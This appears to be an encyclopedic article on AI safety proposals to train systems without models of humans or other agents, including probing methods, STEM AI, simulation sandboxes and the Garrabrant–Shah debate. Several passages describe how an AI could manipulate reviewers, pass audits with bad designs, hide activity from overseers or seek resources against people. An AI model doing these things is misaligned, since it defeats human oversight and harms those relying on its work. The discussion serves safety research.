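# Training AI systems so that they do not learn to model other agents

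## What it means to model another agent, and why some researchers want to prevent it

Agent modelling is the use of information about another goal-directed system to predict what that system will do. People do this routinely, and AI systems learn to do it to some extent when they train on human writing or in environments they share with other agents. Some AI safety researchers have proposed training powerful AI systems in ways that keep them from acquiring this ability. Such a system might design a turbine or prove a theorem while having very little information about the people who set the task. Proponents hope that people could then check its work more reliably, and that it would lack the means to manipulate them. The usefulness of the idea depends on whether the restriction still holds once the system becomes very capable, and on how far the system falls behind rivals trained without it.

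### Learners, agents and agent models

A learner is a system that gets its behaviour from training, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the system to lower a measure of error (the loss) or raise a reward. An agent is a system that acts in pursuit of goals. Some definitions, such as the one in *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), also require an agent to observe the effects of its actions and adapt to them.

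*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines a model of another agent as a function that takes some part of the interaction so far, $H$, and returns a prediction about that agent, such as its next action or current goal. To predict actions, the function estimates $P(a_j \mid H)$, the probability that agent $j$ chooses action $a_j$ after history $H$. Safety questions call for a looser definition, in which an agent model is any information inside a learner that helps it predict what another goal-directed system will do, because that information matters wherever it is stored. If the other system is a person, the agent model is a human model.

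Agent models vary widely in what they contain. The simplest contain only patterns in how something moves. Albrecht and Stone describe a program for robot football that sorted recorded movements of opposing teams into clusters. It predicted the rest of a half-finished movement by matching it to one of the clusters, without representing what the opponents were trying to do.

A richer model of an agent includes its goals. One benchmark trains a learner on scenes in which a figure crosses a bridge instead of walking around a pit, then tests it on scenes in which the figure can go through a hole in a barrier. A learner that has learned the figure's goal, which is to reach the far side with little effort, predicts the new scene correctly, while having learned only that figures cross bridges doesn't help.

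Modeling another agent can also involve modeling its beliefs, which may be false. Suppose that a barista, Noor, fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer who asked for it, and a coworker swaps in almond milk while she isn't looking. To predict what Noor does next, a learner has to represent what she believes is in the pitcher separately from what is actually in it. Beliefs can also nest, as when one player reasons about what a second player expects of the first. In some of the formal methods that Albrecht and Stone survey, this recursion stops at a fixed depth, where other agents are treated only as noise in the environment.

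The most detailed agent models describe individual people. A tutoring program may model what a particular student knows and what misconceptions they have, and use this to choose the next exercise. A developer could try to stop a learner at any of these levels, but a method that prevents it from modeling beliefs may still let it learn regularities in how agents move.

Engineers sometimes build an agent model on purpose, as a separate part of a program, but agent modelling can also be implicit. Albrecht and Stone give the example of programs that carry several ready-made strategies and learn which one to follow, an approach that has worked in poker. Each strategy may be the best reply to one type of opponent, so choosing a strategy amounts to guessing the opponent's type, even though no part of the program outputs a prediction about the opponent.

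Training can produce the same effect without anyone designing for it. A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text. In a story about Noor, the next word may depend on whether she saw the swap. A network that tracks what she saw will predict better, so training favours this tracking. There is no separate module to delete, so anyone who wants to remove the information must first find it.

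### How researchers look for agent models

The simplest method is to test behaviour. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes the classic form of the false-belief task, which psychologists devised for children. Sally puts her sandwich on the table and leaves the room. Anne moves it under the couch. The child has to say where the sandwich is, and where Sally will look for it when she returns. A child who answers "on the table" to the second question has distinguished Sally's belief from the facts. This is a central part of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others. In one study that Hu and colleagues review, the 2023 language model GPT-4 solved 75% of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds.

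Such scores can mislead in both directions. If Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, "kitchen" is a good guess about where Anne will look because forks tend to be in kitchens, so a right answer may involve no reasoning about Anne. Several language models answered correctly about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", then failed when testers made the bag transparent. They might have a weak grasp of belief, or only of transparency, and human participants also did worse on the altered stories. Misleading failures are the greater danger for a developer who wants to certify that a learner has no agent model, because the learner could fail the test and still have one.

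A probe bypasses the answers and tests the network's internals. It is a small predictor that researchers train on a network's activations, the numbers that the network computes while it processes an input. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used probes on Mistral-7B, a fairly small language model. They fed it stories like Noor's, each followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and recorded the output of every attention head (one of the many units that carry information between words). For each head they then fitted the formula

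$$\hat{y} = \sigma(xW + b),$$

where $x$ is the head's activation, $W$ and $b$ are fitted weights, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability. One set of probes had to say whether the statement was true in fact. Another had to say whether it was true as far as the character knew. Many heads gave away the facts. On the character's belief most heads did no better than chance, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

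The pattern also appears outside text. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that many heads in a model that processes video contain decodable information about what a character in a simple grid world believes.

The Mistral result also illustrates why a failed probe does not show that the information is absent. If Zhu and colleagues had sampled only a few heads and missed the informative ones, they would have wrongly concluded that the information was not there. A probe can also fail because of how the information is encoded. Suppose that one unit in a network holds a random bit $a$, and another holds 1 exactly when $a$ differs from a second random bit $b$. The two units determine $b$, but a linear probe like the one above, trained on both of them, does no better than chance. A more flexible probe would recover $b$ easily. Finally, any probe tests only for the property that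 its makers thought to label.

A successful probe has its own gap, since a network may carry information that it never uses. To close it, researchers intervene: they alter the activations while the network runs and see whether its answers change. Zhu and colleagues did this on two-option questions about what a character believes. Where the character's belief was false, Mistral-7B began at 33% accuracy, worse than a coin toss. Pushing selected heads in the direction that a probe had associated with "true for the character, false in fact" raised the figure to 66%. A push in a random direction left it at 33%. (Accuracy on stories in which the character's belief was true fell from 95% to 85%, so the push had a price.)

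The model failed the behavioural test badly, and most of its heads failed the probe, but it still contained the information in a usable form. The intervention could also have been misleading, since pushing along the direction for the character's belief alone, ignoring the facts, changed almost nothing. These tools can show that a learner has an agent model, but they are much less able to show that it has none, which is what a developer who restricts training would need to know.

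### The case against human models

*Behaviorist genie*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, is an early statement of the idea. It describes an AI that carries out limited tasks and represents minds only through an approved, restricted class of models, somewhat as a behaviourist psychologist avoids discussing inner life. Among many other things, its builders would need a reliable way to detect whenever the AI was modelling a human.

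Ramana Kumar, then a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the case at length in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). The paper is about artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most kinds of intellectual work. Nobody can write down human values in full, so much safety research aims to have such a system learn them from what people say, do and approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures used as a substitute for it, such as asking whether they approve. A human model captures the procedure, and a system that optimises hard enough for approval may get it without doing what people want.

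Their main example is an AI system that designs mass transit for a new city. Its builders are fairly confident, but not certain, that it is safe. They run it in a sandbox on data from invented cities, then on data from stranger ones, and it returns reasonable-looking designs with metrics and supporting arguments. They then have to decide whether to use it on the real city.

Kumar and Garrabrant argue that when an AI system designs a transport system, how far its builders can trust their own review of the design depends on whether the AI models people. The builders have only human judgement to rely on, so their review measures whether the design looks good to people. If the AI has no information about what looks good to people, a bad design passes only by luck. An AI with that information can find a design that satisfies the reviewers but serves passengers poorly. This risk is greatest when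 a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good one.

Some invented numbers make the point concrete. Suppose that half of a system's designs are good, that good designs pass review 90% of the time, and that bad ones slip through 10% of the time. Then

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{passes}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.90.$$

If the system instead has a model of its reviewers good enough that 80% of its bad designs pass, the same formula gives about 0.53. The builders then learn almost nothing from the review.

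A critic could object that the calculation holds the share of good designs fixed. If modelling people helped the system to get nine designs in ten right, a design that passed even this weak review would be good with probability 0.91. But the review would raise the probability only from 0.90 to 0.91, so the builders would already have to know that the system was that good. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument is about how much an audit can reveal, and it leaves open which system designs better transit. They argue that human modelling raises the mutual information (the amount that one thing reveals about another) between a system's outputs and the judgement that people use to audit them. Similarly, an exam tells the examiner less about a student who has prepared from past papers.

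Removing human models does not make the audit fully independent. When reviewers reject a flawed design, the builders debug the system and try again, and over many rounds this selects for designs that fool the reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection pressure weaker because it acts once per round of debugging, whereas a system with a human model can optimise against human judgement every time it runs.

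They are also concerned about bugs. Even a correct theory of safe AI could be implemented incorrectly, and faulty behaviour seems to them more dangerous when it depends on human preferences. In their simplified example, a flipped sign makes a system minimise what it was meant to maximise, which would make a solver of abstract puzzles useless but would be catastrophic in a system meant to satisfy human preferences.

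A good psychological model of the people involved also makes it easier for a system to hack past safeguards, hide its activity and deceive its overseers. Kumar and Garrabrant hold that human modelling is very close to manipulation in the space of possible designs. *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) transcribes a later conversation in which Garrabrant explained that by "close" he meant that the two would look similar to an overseer inspecting the system's internals. He guessed that with twenty years of effort, people might learn to tell a system thinking about physics from one thinking about humans, but he saw no hope of telling a system that models people legitimately from one that models them in order to manipulate them.

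An AI system that has an accurate account of human values and cares about satisfying them is also vulnerable to threats, because an outsider can threaten those values to get what they want from the system.

The remaining two reasons depend on a stronger premise, that a system which models human preferences may end up simulating something like a human. The first is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "mind crime", the mistreatment of morally significant beings that exist inside a computation. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might share whatever makes a person matter morally. The second is the risk of unexpected agents. A search for the best way to predict goal-directed reasoners may produce a system that contains a goal-directed reasoner with aims of its own. Kumar and Garrabrant think that human modelling raises this second risk only slightly.

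These arguments support different restrictions. A crude statistical model of what reviewers approve is enough to spoil an audit, so the transit argument applies even to simple models of people, while mind crime is a concern only with very detailed ones. Most of the case for restriction also concerns models of people in particular. A system that had learned to predict ants or chess programs would threaten the independence of a human audit only if that knowledge carried over to people.

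### Very well or not at all

Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should model humans very well if doing so is a good idea, and not at all if it is a bad one. They compare the choice to a configuration bit that a research programme should set early. They say little about why modelling humans only moderately well is so bad, but the transit example suggests a reason: a rough model of approval may be good enough to get bad designs past reviewers but not accurate enough to track what people want. In the 2021 conversation, Rohin Shah, also of DeepMind, preferred to think of human modelling as a scale from 0 to 10, and argued that a system's place on it depends mainly on its task. If he is right, a developer cannot simply choose zero for a task that involves people.

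*Thoughts on Human Models* concedes much of this. It states that its case is not meant to be decisive, and it sets out several difficulties. One is that it is unclear how anyone would use a system without human models to bring about a good future, even if the system proved theorems superbly or solved atomically precise manufacturing. Somebody would still have to translate human purposes into tasks that make no reference to humans.

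A system can also learn to model humans despite efforts to prevent it. The specification for a transit system, for example, can hardly avoid describing the people who will use it. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about their designers, and they contain more if the designers adapted them from human problems. This makes it uncertain whether any restriction can hold, because a more capable learner can presumably extract more from the same information.

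The last two difficulties concern competition. Explicit objectives tend to leave out things that people care about, so researchers want machines to work out what their users mean. Nobody has shown how to automate that without modelling the users. Modelling humans may also be the best way to perform well on many tasks, for instance because a system does them best by copying some part of human thought. The copied part could carry information about human preferences that nobody knows how to separate out.

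Kumar and Garrabrant still wanted far more practical work on the alternative. They noted that a system that learns in a procedurally generated virtual world, which a program builds by rule, seems much less likely to develop human models than one that learns from human text and video. This contrast suggests the first two of the regimes that researchers have since discussed or borrowed from neighbouring fields.

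An agent-free environment is a training world in which only the learner pursues goals. Data filtering removes documents about people, or about agents generally, before training begins, as in the proposal for a "STEM AI" that would learn only from science and engineering. An information bottleneck penalises a network for carrying more information about its input than its task requires, in the hope that the network will drop information about agents. Adversarial removal trains a network so that a second network cannot use its internal representation to recover the features that predict what agents will do.

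## The proposed training regimes and the first arguments over them

### Worlds built by a program

Kumar and Garrabrant described their procedurally generated world in only one sentence, but the procedure is easy to infer. A program builds a landscape from rules and random numbers, sets a task in it and computes the reward. The learner sees only the landscape and its own score. It never sees human writing, film or recorded behaviour, and the scheme depends on the learner's resulting ignorance of people for its safety. Kumar and Garrabrant named no check on the finished system. They thought some results from safety research based on human feedback might carry over if a purely algorithmic judge replaced the human.

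A generated world can still contain agents. Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues (2022), in *Avalon*, introduced generated 3D worlds where a learner survives by crossing terrain, hunting or gathering food and avoiding hazards. Even without people in the world, a good hunter has to predict where fleeing prey will run. In XLand, a generated world from DeepMind, other players can be part of the goal itself. *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained* describes a goal that a learner can meet by seeing an opponent while it is near a black cube. The same account puts the number of possible layouts at $10^{16}$ and possible games at $10^{18}$. Nobody could check them all for games that reward predicting an opponent, so a developer who wants a world without agents has to build that restriction into the generator.

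### STEM AI

Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, described a more definite procedure called STEM AI (for science, technology, engineering and mathematics) in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model only on abstract problems from these fields and use transparency tools, which let people examine a network's internal computations, to make sure that the model isn't representing anything outside them. Hubinger hoped that such a model could solve very hard technical problems while being far less able to trick people than a model that understood them. The scheme needs evidence that a network is *not* representing something, and probes are poor at providing it.

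Hubinger judged each proposal in his overview by four criteria. The first is outer alignment, which a proposal meets if people would like the behaviour of a system that really pursued its training objective. He thought STEM AI probably fails this test, because he expected the best possible solvers of technical problems to have convergent instrumental goals that would put them at odds with people. These are intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, that help with almost any final goal. STEM AI might still be safe overall if other methods kept systems from pursuing such goals in practice, and he thought the absence of human models could make that significantly easier.

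Inner alignment is about whether training produces a model that tries to achieve the objective. Hubinger found a gap in the sandbox here. A model that considers only its own technical problems could create other models, and these might consider things outside the sandbox. Suppose a STEM AI has to control a chemical plant, and the best controller it can find is a program that keeps learning after installation. Even if the developers had inspected the STEM AI and found no thoughts about people, they would not know from that inspection what the controller would learn once it had to deal with operators.

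Hubinger saw two possible remedies and wasn't sure which was right. Developers could try to prevent mesa-optimisation, in which a trained network itself searches for ways to reach some goal. Or they could allow only myopic search, which evaluates an output by a fixed standard and ignores its later consequences. He suggested that either condition might be easier to enforce in a system that doesn't model humans, because modelling an agent makes a system more likely to become agent-like itself.

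The last two criteria concern competition. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the procedure without losing that lead. Hubinger thought this depended on how hard technical problems are for machine learning compared with language or robotics. By 2020 there had been progress on theorem proving and protein folding, but he thought it was unclear how far it would scale. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system can do what people want advanced AI to do. A system confined to technical problems would have far fewer uses, though Hubinger thought nanotechnology or cures for major diseases could be worth more than anything other forms of AI would produce. The advantage might even be large enough to let the system's owners invest heavily in making more general systems safe.

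STEM AI is a much worse proposal if the main purpose of the first advanced AI is to help align the second. Aligning an AI with people involves thinking about people, and the safety of a STEM AI depends on its never doing so. Hubinger noted that, for this reason, it was the only proposal on his list that could not be used for alignment work. It could even do harm, by producing technology that makes powerful AI easier to build but no easier to align. Developers could use a STEM AI to work on technologies that might help indirectly, such as whole-brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a brain on a computer), but he found it quite unclear whether this would work.

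### Keeping the agents and hiding the real world

Removing other agents from training may also remove what makes a learner intelligent. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that training a general intelligence takes a long sequence of suitable tasks, and that designing one may be very difficult. Other agents provide such a sequence automatically. When a learner plays Go against copies of itself, its opponents improve as fast as it does, so the task stays at the right level of difficulty.

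Ngo extended this to many agents in a large simulated world, each rewarded for gathering virtual food. To gather more than their rivals, they might work out the physics of their world, invent ways to communicate, or form coalitions, none of which is directly rewarded. His main evidence was human evolution, which over a very long period gave people general skills such as abstraction, long-term memory and theory of mind. With these skills, a person needs only a few years of learning to do a modern job.

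If general intelligence arises in this way, removing the other agents from training may produce a narrow learner, while keeping them gives the learner practice at modelling agents. Ngo, however, called the multi-agent route only fairly plausible, and he allowed that challenges from a complex environment could play a similar role for a lone learner. He also considered starting with competition among agents and moving to simpler, safer tasks once intelligent behaviour had appeared. The later training could then exclude other agents, but the learner would presumably keep much of what it had already learned about them.

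For safety, Ngo proposed adding people to the simulated world and giving the learner large rewards for obeying human instructions there, so that obedience would become one of its basic motivations. Jake Cannell (2022), in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, also wanted training worlds full of agents, but he proposed excluding real people and all knowledge of the real world.

Cannell's simulation sandbox, or "simbox", resembles a survival game. AI agents grow up in a world with roughly pre-industrial knowledge, where they cooperate, compete and learn to predict one another. If the story needs powerful devices, the designers use magic instead of technology. The agents never encounter the concepts of a computer or a simulation, and Cannell argued that this ignorance matters more for containment than their intelligence. He wrote that a genius raised in a village around 400 BCE would probably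 become a farmer, and might at best become a Plato.

Panels of human judges then score how each agent treats the others, and narrow AI tools learn to predict their ratings so that the scoring can scale up. The judges can also inspect the agents' thoughts. The scores are used only outside the simulation, so an agent can't learn to please the judges. In one of the hardest tests, the agent that has won control of its world must choose between giving up its life to revive and empower all the others, and keeping power at their expense.

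A test like this measures character only if the agent doesn't know it is being tested. Cannell worried less about agents that hack their way out than about agents that invent religion. Agents that believe a god will judge them after death have a selfish reason to behave well, so the judges can no longer tell whether they are altruistic.

The safety of this scheme depends on each learner modeling other agents. Cannell wanted the learner to build good models of what others want, and then to have those models replace its own goals. Withholding information protects the tests and keeps an untested agent contained. The restriction is temporary because the tests are meant to select a design for use in the real world, where it would have to learn about people.

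Even the temporary restriction would be hard to keep. Cannell suggested that the simplest simbox could be a text game run by a language model. A model trained on human writing would pass on much of what the box is meant to keep out, because it has little else to draw on when it writes the game's villages and quarrels.

*Blog post review*, an assessment of Cannell's proposal, concentrates on how much computing power it would need. A small simulated village may be enough to expose an agent with no conscience, but testing how an agent treats outsiders takes a much larger society. Simulating one might need so much computing power that the method couldn't compete, or that developers would release an agent with too little testing. Cannell replied that large populations need almost no extra computing power. He argued that memory is scarcer than processing power on current chips, so efficient training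 already runs many agents that share most of their parameters. The reviewer remained sceptical, and had already questioned whether agents that share so much of their minds can vary enough to test different instincts.

### Leaks and secrets

In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered hiding information about people from an AI for a narrower purpose. An AI trained to answer questions using people's answers could learn either to report what it knows or to predict what a person would say. Both strategies score well as long as the people are right, but their answers differ when the people are mistaken. Christiano worried that prediction might be easier to learn. If the AI knew too little about people to predict them, it might have to answer honestly.

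Christiano's first objection was that information about people would leak through the environment. If an AI already has a model of people for some other purpose, it can reuse that model to predict their answers, and withholding all information about people would prevent this. But a realistic environment contains things people have made, such as tools, roads and computer programs, and these are evidence of how their makers reasoned and which concepts came naturally to them. An AI could use this evidence to predict answers, while an honest strategy might have no use for it. Christiano thought moderate leakage might be fine, but it would still make him uncomfortable.

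The second objection would apply even if the environment leaked nothing. An AI that answers questions has to translate between its own description of the world and the one people use. An AI monitoring a warehouse, for example, might internally track thousands of correlations between sensor readings, while people ask it whether the door is locked or whether anyone is inside. It learns from the correct answers which patterns in its readings correspond to "door" and "locked". With enough answers, it can also infer how people conceive of a warehouse, and therefore what someone watching the same cameras would believe. The developers can't withhold this information, because it is in the training answers.

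Christiano also worried more generally about relying on secrecy. Cryptographers try to build systems that stay secure even when an attacker knows everything about the method except a secret key. An AI that is safe only while it remains ignorant of certain facts lacks this protection, because the facts stay the same while the learner gets better at working them out. He preferred methods that would still work if the AI understood both people and its own training. Where he did hope to make training too complex for an AI to reason about, he imagined including other machine-learning systems in the process so that its complexity could grow along with the learner.

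His one concession was that hiding information about people defeats both of the arguments he had recently published for why honest answering would be hard to train. If other approaches failed, he could imagine returning to this one and looking for further loopholes in those arguments, but he was "not nearly that desperate yet".

The objection about translation applies to systems that learn from people's answers, but not to one that learns to design turbines from a simulator's measurements of efficiency. The leaks and the worry about secrecy remain even for the turbine system. How much a system learns about people may therefore depend on who or what grades its work.

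### Feedback on results and feedback on reasoning

Garrabrant and Shah discussed this question in their 2021 conversation. Their main example was iterated amplification, which Christiano had proposed. In this method, a person answers questions with the help of an AI, the AI trains to imitate the answers the two produce together, and the improved AI then helps the person with the next round.

Garrabrant thought it plausible that a highly capable system is much easier to align if it works only on something like physics and has no human models. He worried that methods like iterated amplification would reintroduce human models, because the system learns from people regardless of its task. Shah answered that the task matters far more than the source of the feedback. He said a physics system trained by iterated amplification would mostly learn physics and could be highly capable while knowing little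 about people.

Garrabrant replied that iterated amplification also asks the person to oversee how the work is done, which draws on much more of what is human than solving an equation does. Shah then restated the point in terms both accepted, saying that feedback on results can be fairly independent of people, but feedback on the process behind them probably can't be, because nobody has a correct, human-independent way to judge reasoning.

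Suppose a system designs magnets. A simulator can score the strength of each magnet's field, and the score will be nearly the same whoever wrote the simulator. If a person also grades the system's reasoning, the grades will depend on which shortcuts that person tolerates and which explanations they find clear. Over many designs, the system can learn a lot about that person from the grades.

Shah illustrated the difference with numbers he said he had made up. Feedback on process might multiply the information about people tenfold in physics but add only 1% in marketing, where the task already requires so much of it. The example shows how both speakers could be partly right. The task mostly determines the amount of information about people, but the form of the feedback matters most where the task involves people least, which is where a developer would try to avoid human models. Shah said at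 the end that he hadn't appreciated this point before the conversation.

Neither man wanted to solve the problem by having developers stop grading the reasoning. Such methods are attractive in large part because feedback on process gives people some say in how a system reaches its answers. Without it, a system may reason in any way that scores well, including ways that nobody understands. Garrabrant regarded this as one of two different kinds of risk. A system that develops its own way of reasoning may be too alien to understand, while one that learns from human reasoning may be impossible to oversee properly, because legitimate and manipulative uses of its human models look alike. He didn't claim to know which was worse, and he wanted researchers to keep both options open.

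They also disagreed about whether learning to reason without human examples is practical. Shah accepted that it works for some scientific problems, such as the protein-structure prediction done by AlphaFold, but he would have bet against it for scientific reasoning in general. He thought a learner that starts from nothing might need something like a rerun of evolution, whereas it could instead copy human reasoning. Garrabrant thought developers could shorten the search by building in what they know about how good decisions should work. He doubted that people's actual decisions are a much better source than their theories of ideal reasoning. Shah agreed that building in this knowledge would help somewhat, since he thought every piece of good decision-making that developers specify speeds up learning, but he said that learning from human reasoning supplies a great many pieces at once.

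Shah thought a STEM system might well be the safer choice if it were only somewhat more intelligent than people, since it would need to understand people to betray them successfully. If the system were far more intelligent than that, he was much more afraid of the STEM version than of one trained with human feedback. A STEM system with goals of its own might want more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world. It could then learn about people very quickly and act against them. A system trained with human feedback would also know about people, but its developers would at least have tried to make it do what they want.

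Garrabrant didn't want to rely on such a system indefinitely. He gave an example, which he called silly, of a system that turns Jupiter into a supercomputer and invents brain scanning so that a vast number of simulated people can deliberate about what to do next. Both men considered the STEM route unlikely to succeed. Shah expected a different route to work and thought it more than a hundred times as likely to succeed. Garrabrant had no route he expected to work, so he still thought an unlikely plan with unfamiliar risks was worth studying.

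### The information needed to choose good behaviour

Shah had made a broader objection in a reply to *Thoughts on Human Models*: avoiding human models necessarily costs a lot of performance. An AI system could behave in an enormous number of ways, and people want only a few of them. Each bit of information about the desired behaviour halves the number of candidates, so choosing one out of $N$ equally likely candidates takes

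$$\log_2 N$$

bits. In Shah's view the most useful systems will be those that obtain the most bits about what people want and interpret them correctly. A system with that much information understands people very well, whether or not anyone meant it to, and so brings back the problems that Kumar and Garrabrant described. A developer who wants to avoid those problems has to supply fewer bits and accept a less useful system.

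Choosing among 1,024 possible plans for a transit system takes 10 bits of information. Requirements on cost, capacity and travel time might rule out all but 32 plans, which provides 5 of those bits. The other 5 concern matters such as whether residents would rather lose a park or live beside a viaduct. An AI that lacks this information has to guess or leave the choice to people.

How much a system loses this way depends on the task. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of what people would like to be true, so a system that proves theorems needs little information about what people want beyond the choice of theorem. An assistant that has to work out what its user means loses much more. Shah's "necessarily" is therefore persuasive for general-purpose systems and much weaker for those Hubinger had in mind.

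Kumar and Garrabrant listed several lines of safety research that do not depend on human models. One is impact measures, which penalise a system for changing the world in ways that its task doesn't require. Shah replied that such methods look independent of people only because their proponents argue that they are safe, but usually not that they are useful. The rule "prefer plans with little impact" supplies a few bits of information about what people want. He worried that an impact measure strong enough to prevent every catastrophe would probably produce a system that never does anything. He made one exception, for tools that work to a formal specification, but he expected there to be a limit on how useful these could be.

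A developer might accept a weaker system for the sake of safety, but Shah doubted that this would help unless everyone else did the same. That could happen through very strong international coordination, or if one developer got so far ahead that it could use its system to stop others from building dangerous ones. In the second case, people would have to make the plan themselves and use the AI for specific contributions, such as a new technology, because an AI without human models couldn't predict how society would respond to its actions. Shah thought this was a very specific set of futures and found it hard to see how such a plan would succeed.

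Neither Shah nor Garrabrant thought that excluding information about people was enough. In the discussion after their conversation, a listener pointed out that a system could reason about agents in general without learning that humans exist. If it suspected that an agent was running its sandbox, it might try to manipulate that agent. Shah agreed that a developer who takes this approach should probably exclude reasoning about agency as well. Garrabrant found such reasoning less frightening than reasoning about people, but he was concerned that it might be convergent, meaning that any sufficiently powerful system would develop it whatever its task. He thought that convergence would doom many plans, and he didn't know which parts of agency, if any, were convergent.

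## Theory: when a task rewards modelling other agents

Whether Garrabrant's worry about convergence is justified depends partly on when training favours systems that model other agents. In simple cases, a short calculation gives the size of their advantage.

### Predicting what an agent writes

The usual loss for a language model is the log loss. The model assigns a probability $q(x)$ to each possible next symbol $x$, and when $x$ appears, the loss is $-\log_2 q(x)$ bits. The loss is 1 bit if the symbol that appears had a probability of 1/2, and 2 bits if it had a probability of 1/4.

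Suppose that two writers use only the letters "a" and "b". One of them writes "a" 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, and a coin toss decides which of them writes a given text. A predictor that ignores who is writing can do no better than give each letter a probability of 1/2, so it loses 1 bit per symbol. A predictor that has identified the writer loses on average only

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits.}$$

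The difference of about 0.53 bits is the mutual information between the writer's identity and the next symbol. The same holds for any hidden agent. Let $Z$ be the agent's type, $X$ the next observation and $H$ everything observed so far, and write $L$ for the lowest average loss that a predictor can reach with the information after the bar. Then knowing the type is worth

$$I(X;Z\mid H) = L(X\mid H) - L(X\mid H,Z).$$

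The predictor can infer who is writing from the text itself. After a single "a", the odds are 9 to 1 that the first writer is writing, the probability of another "a" is 0.82, and the expected loss on the next symbol falls to 0.68 bits. The expected loss averages 0.59 bits after two symbols and approaches 0.47 as the text continues. Over a text of any length, a predictor that infers the writer loses at most 1 bit more in total than one that knew the writer from the start, because identifying one of two equally likely writers takes only 1 bit. Deleting the authors' names from the training set would therefore hardly reduce the reward for telling the authors apart.

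The advantage disappears if a new coin toss picks the writer before every symbol. The text so far then carries no information about who will write the next symbol, even though the writers and their habits are the same. Training rewards a model of an agent's type only if evidence of that type helps to predict something later.

A network could get the whole benefit in this example by tallying how many more "a"s than "b"s it has seen. The tally is an agent model only in the loose sense, since it contains nothing about goals or beliefs. The numbers would be identical if two biased coins had produced the text. Log loss rewards information about whatever produces the data, so it favours a richer agent model only where simpler statistics leave something unexplained, as in the story about Noor.

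The benefit of modelling agents also depends on how much of the training data comes from them. If the two writers supplied one symbol in every thousand, telling them apart would lower the average loss by only about 0.0005 bits per symbol. A small network might do better to use its limited capacity for something else, while a larger one could have room to learn this as well. A filter that leaves rare traces of agents in the data could therefore appear to work on a small network but fail on a large one.

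### Playing against an opponent

In a game, information about the opponent is valuable only if it changes what the player should do. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, a player who chooses each move at random with equal probability earns 0 on average against anyone. If both players do this, they are in a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. A player can work out this strategy from the payoffs without seeing an opponent.

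The uniform strategy also wins nothing from a weak opponent. Against someone who plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, always playing paper earns

$$0.5\times 1 + 0.25\times 0 + 0.25\times(-1) = 0.25$$

points per round. No other strategy does better against this opponent, but the player takes a risk by using it, since an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round.

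The opponents a learner meets in training determine which kind of agent model is useful. If every opponent favours rock, the learner can simply learn to play paper. Its strategy then contains information about those opponents but does not adjust to the one it is facing. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a similar limitation in a widely used family of multi-agent methods, whose trained players have no explicit mechanism for adapting to opponents they did not meet in training.

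Now suppose a third of the opponents favour rock, a third favour paper and a third favour scissors, each to the same degree as before. All three moves are equally common across this population, so every fixed strategy earns 0. A learner that works out its opponent's favoured move from the early rounds can earn 0.25 points in each round after that. Training on this mixture therefore rewards a learner for modelling opponents while it plays.

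A developer who wants a strong player with no information about particular opponents would prefer training to end in equilibrium play. In two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain average result against every opponent, and learners can look for one by playing against themselves, as chess programs have done. However, Holeček and Lisý (2026) note in *NashDreamer* that ordinary policy-gradient training, which makes rewarded actions more likely, can cycle in such games instead of reaching an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, one player shifts towards paper because the other has been playing rock, the other then shifts towards scissors, and so on. Methods that converge add a penalty for straying from a reference strategy.

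Equilibrium play is less useful when the players have interests in common. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each earns 1 point if both keep left or both keep right, and nothing otherwise. Either convention is an equilibrium, and a driver cannot tell from the payoffs which one to expect. A driver who picks a side at random earns half a point on average, while one who knows the local convention earns a full point. Information about the other driver is therefore valuable even though that driver makes no mistakes to exploit.

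A developer can't infer from equilibrium play that a learner has no model of other agents, because the learner may have reached equilibrium by modelling its opponents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) analyses learners in repeated games who observe only one another's moves, so a learner's model of its environment is a model of the other agents. Under the paper's assumptions, these learners eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. This result relies on a 1993 theorem by the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer.

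### What a robust learner must know

Most tasks are not about agents in this direct way, and two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind address the more general question of what a capable learner must know about its environment. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an older result, the good regulator theorem of 1970, shows only that some optimal controller responds deterministically to the system's state, and that this response could be trivial. The theorem is often cited as proof of a stronger claim, that anything which controls a system well must contain a model of it.

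Richens and Everitt describe the environment as a network of variables, with arrows from causes to effects. The learner observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a score called the utility. Someone then changes the environment, for instance by fixing a variable's value, and tells the learner what has changed. The learner has to choose well in the changed environment without further training.

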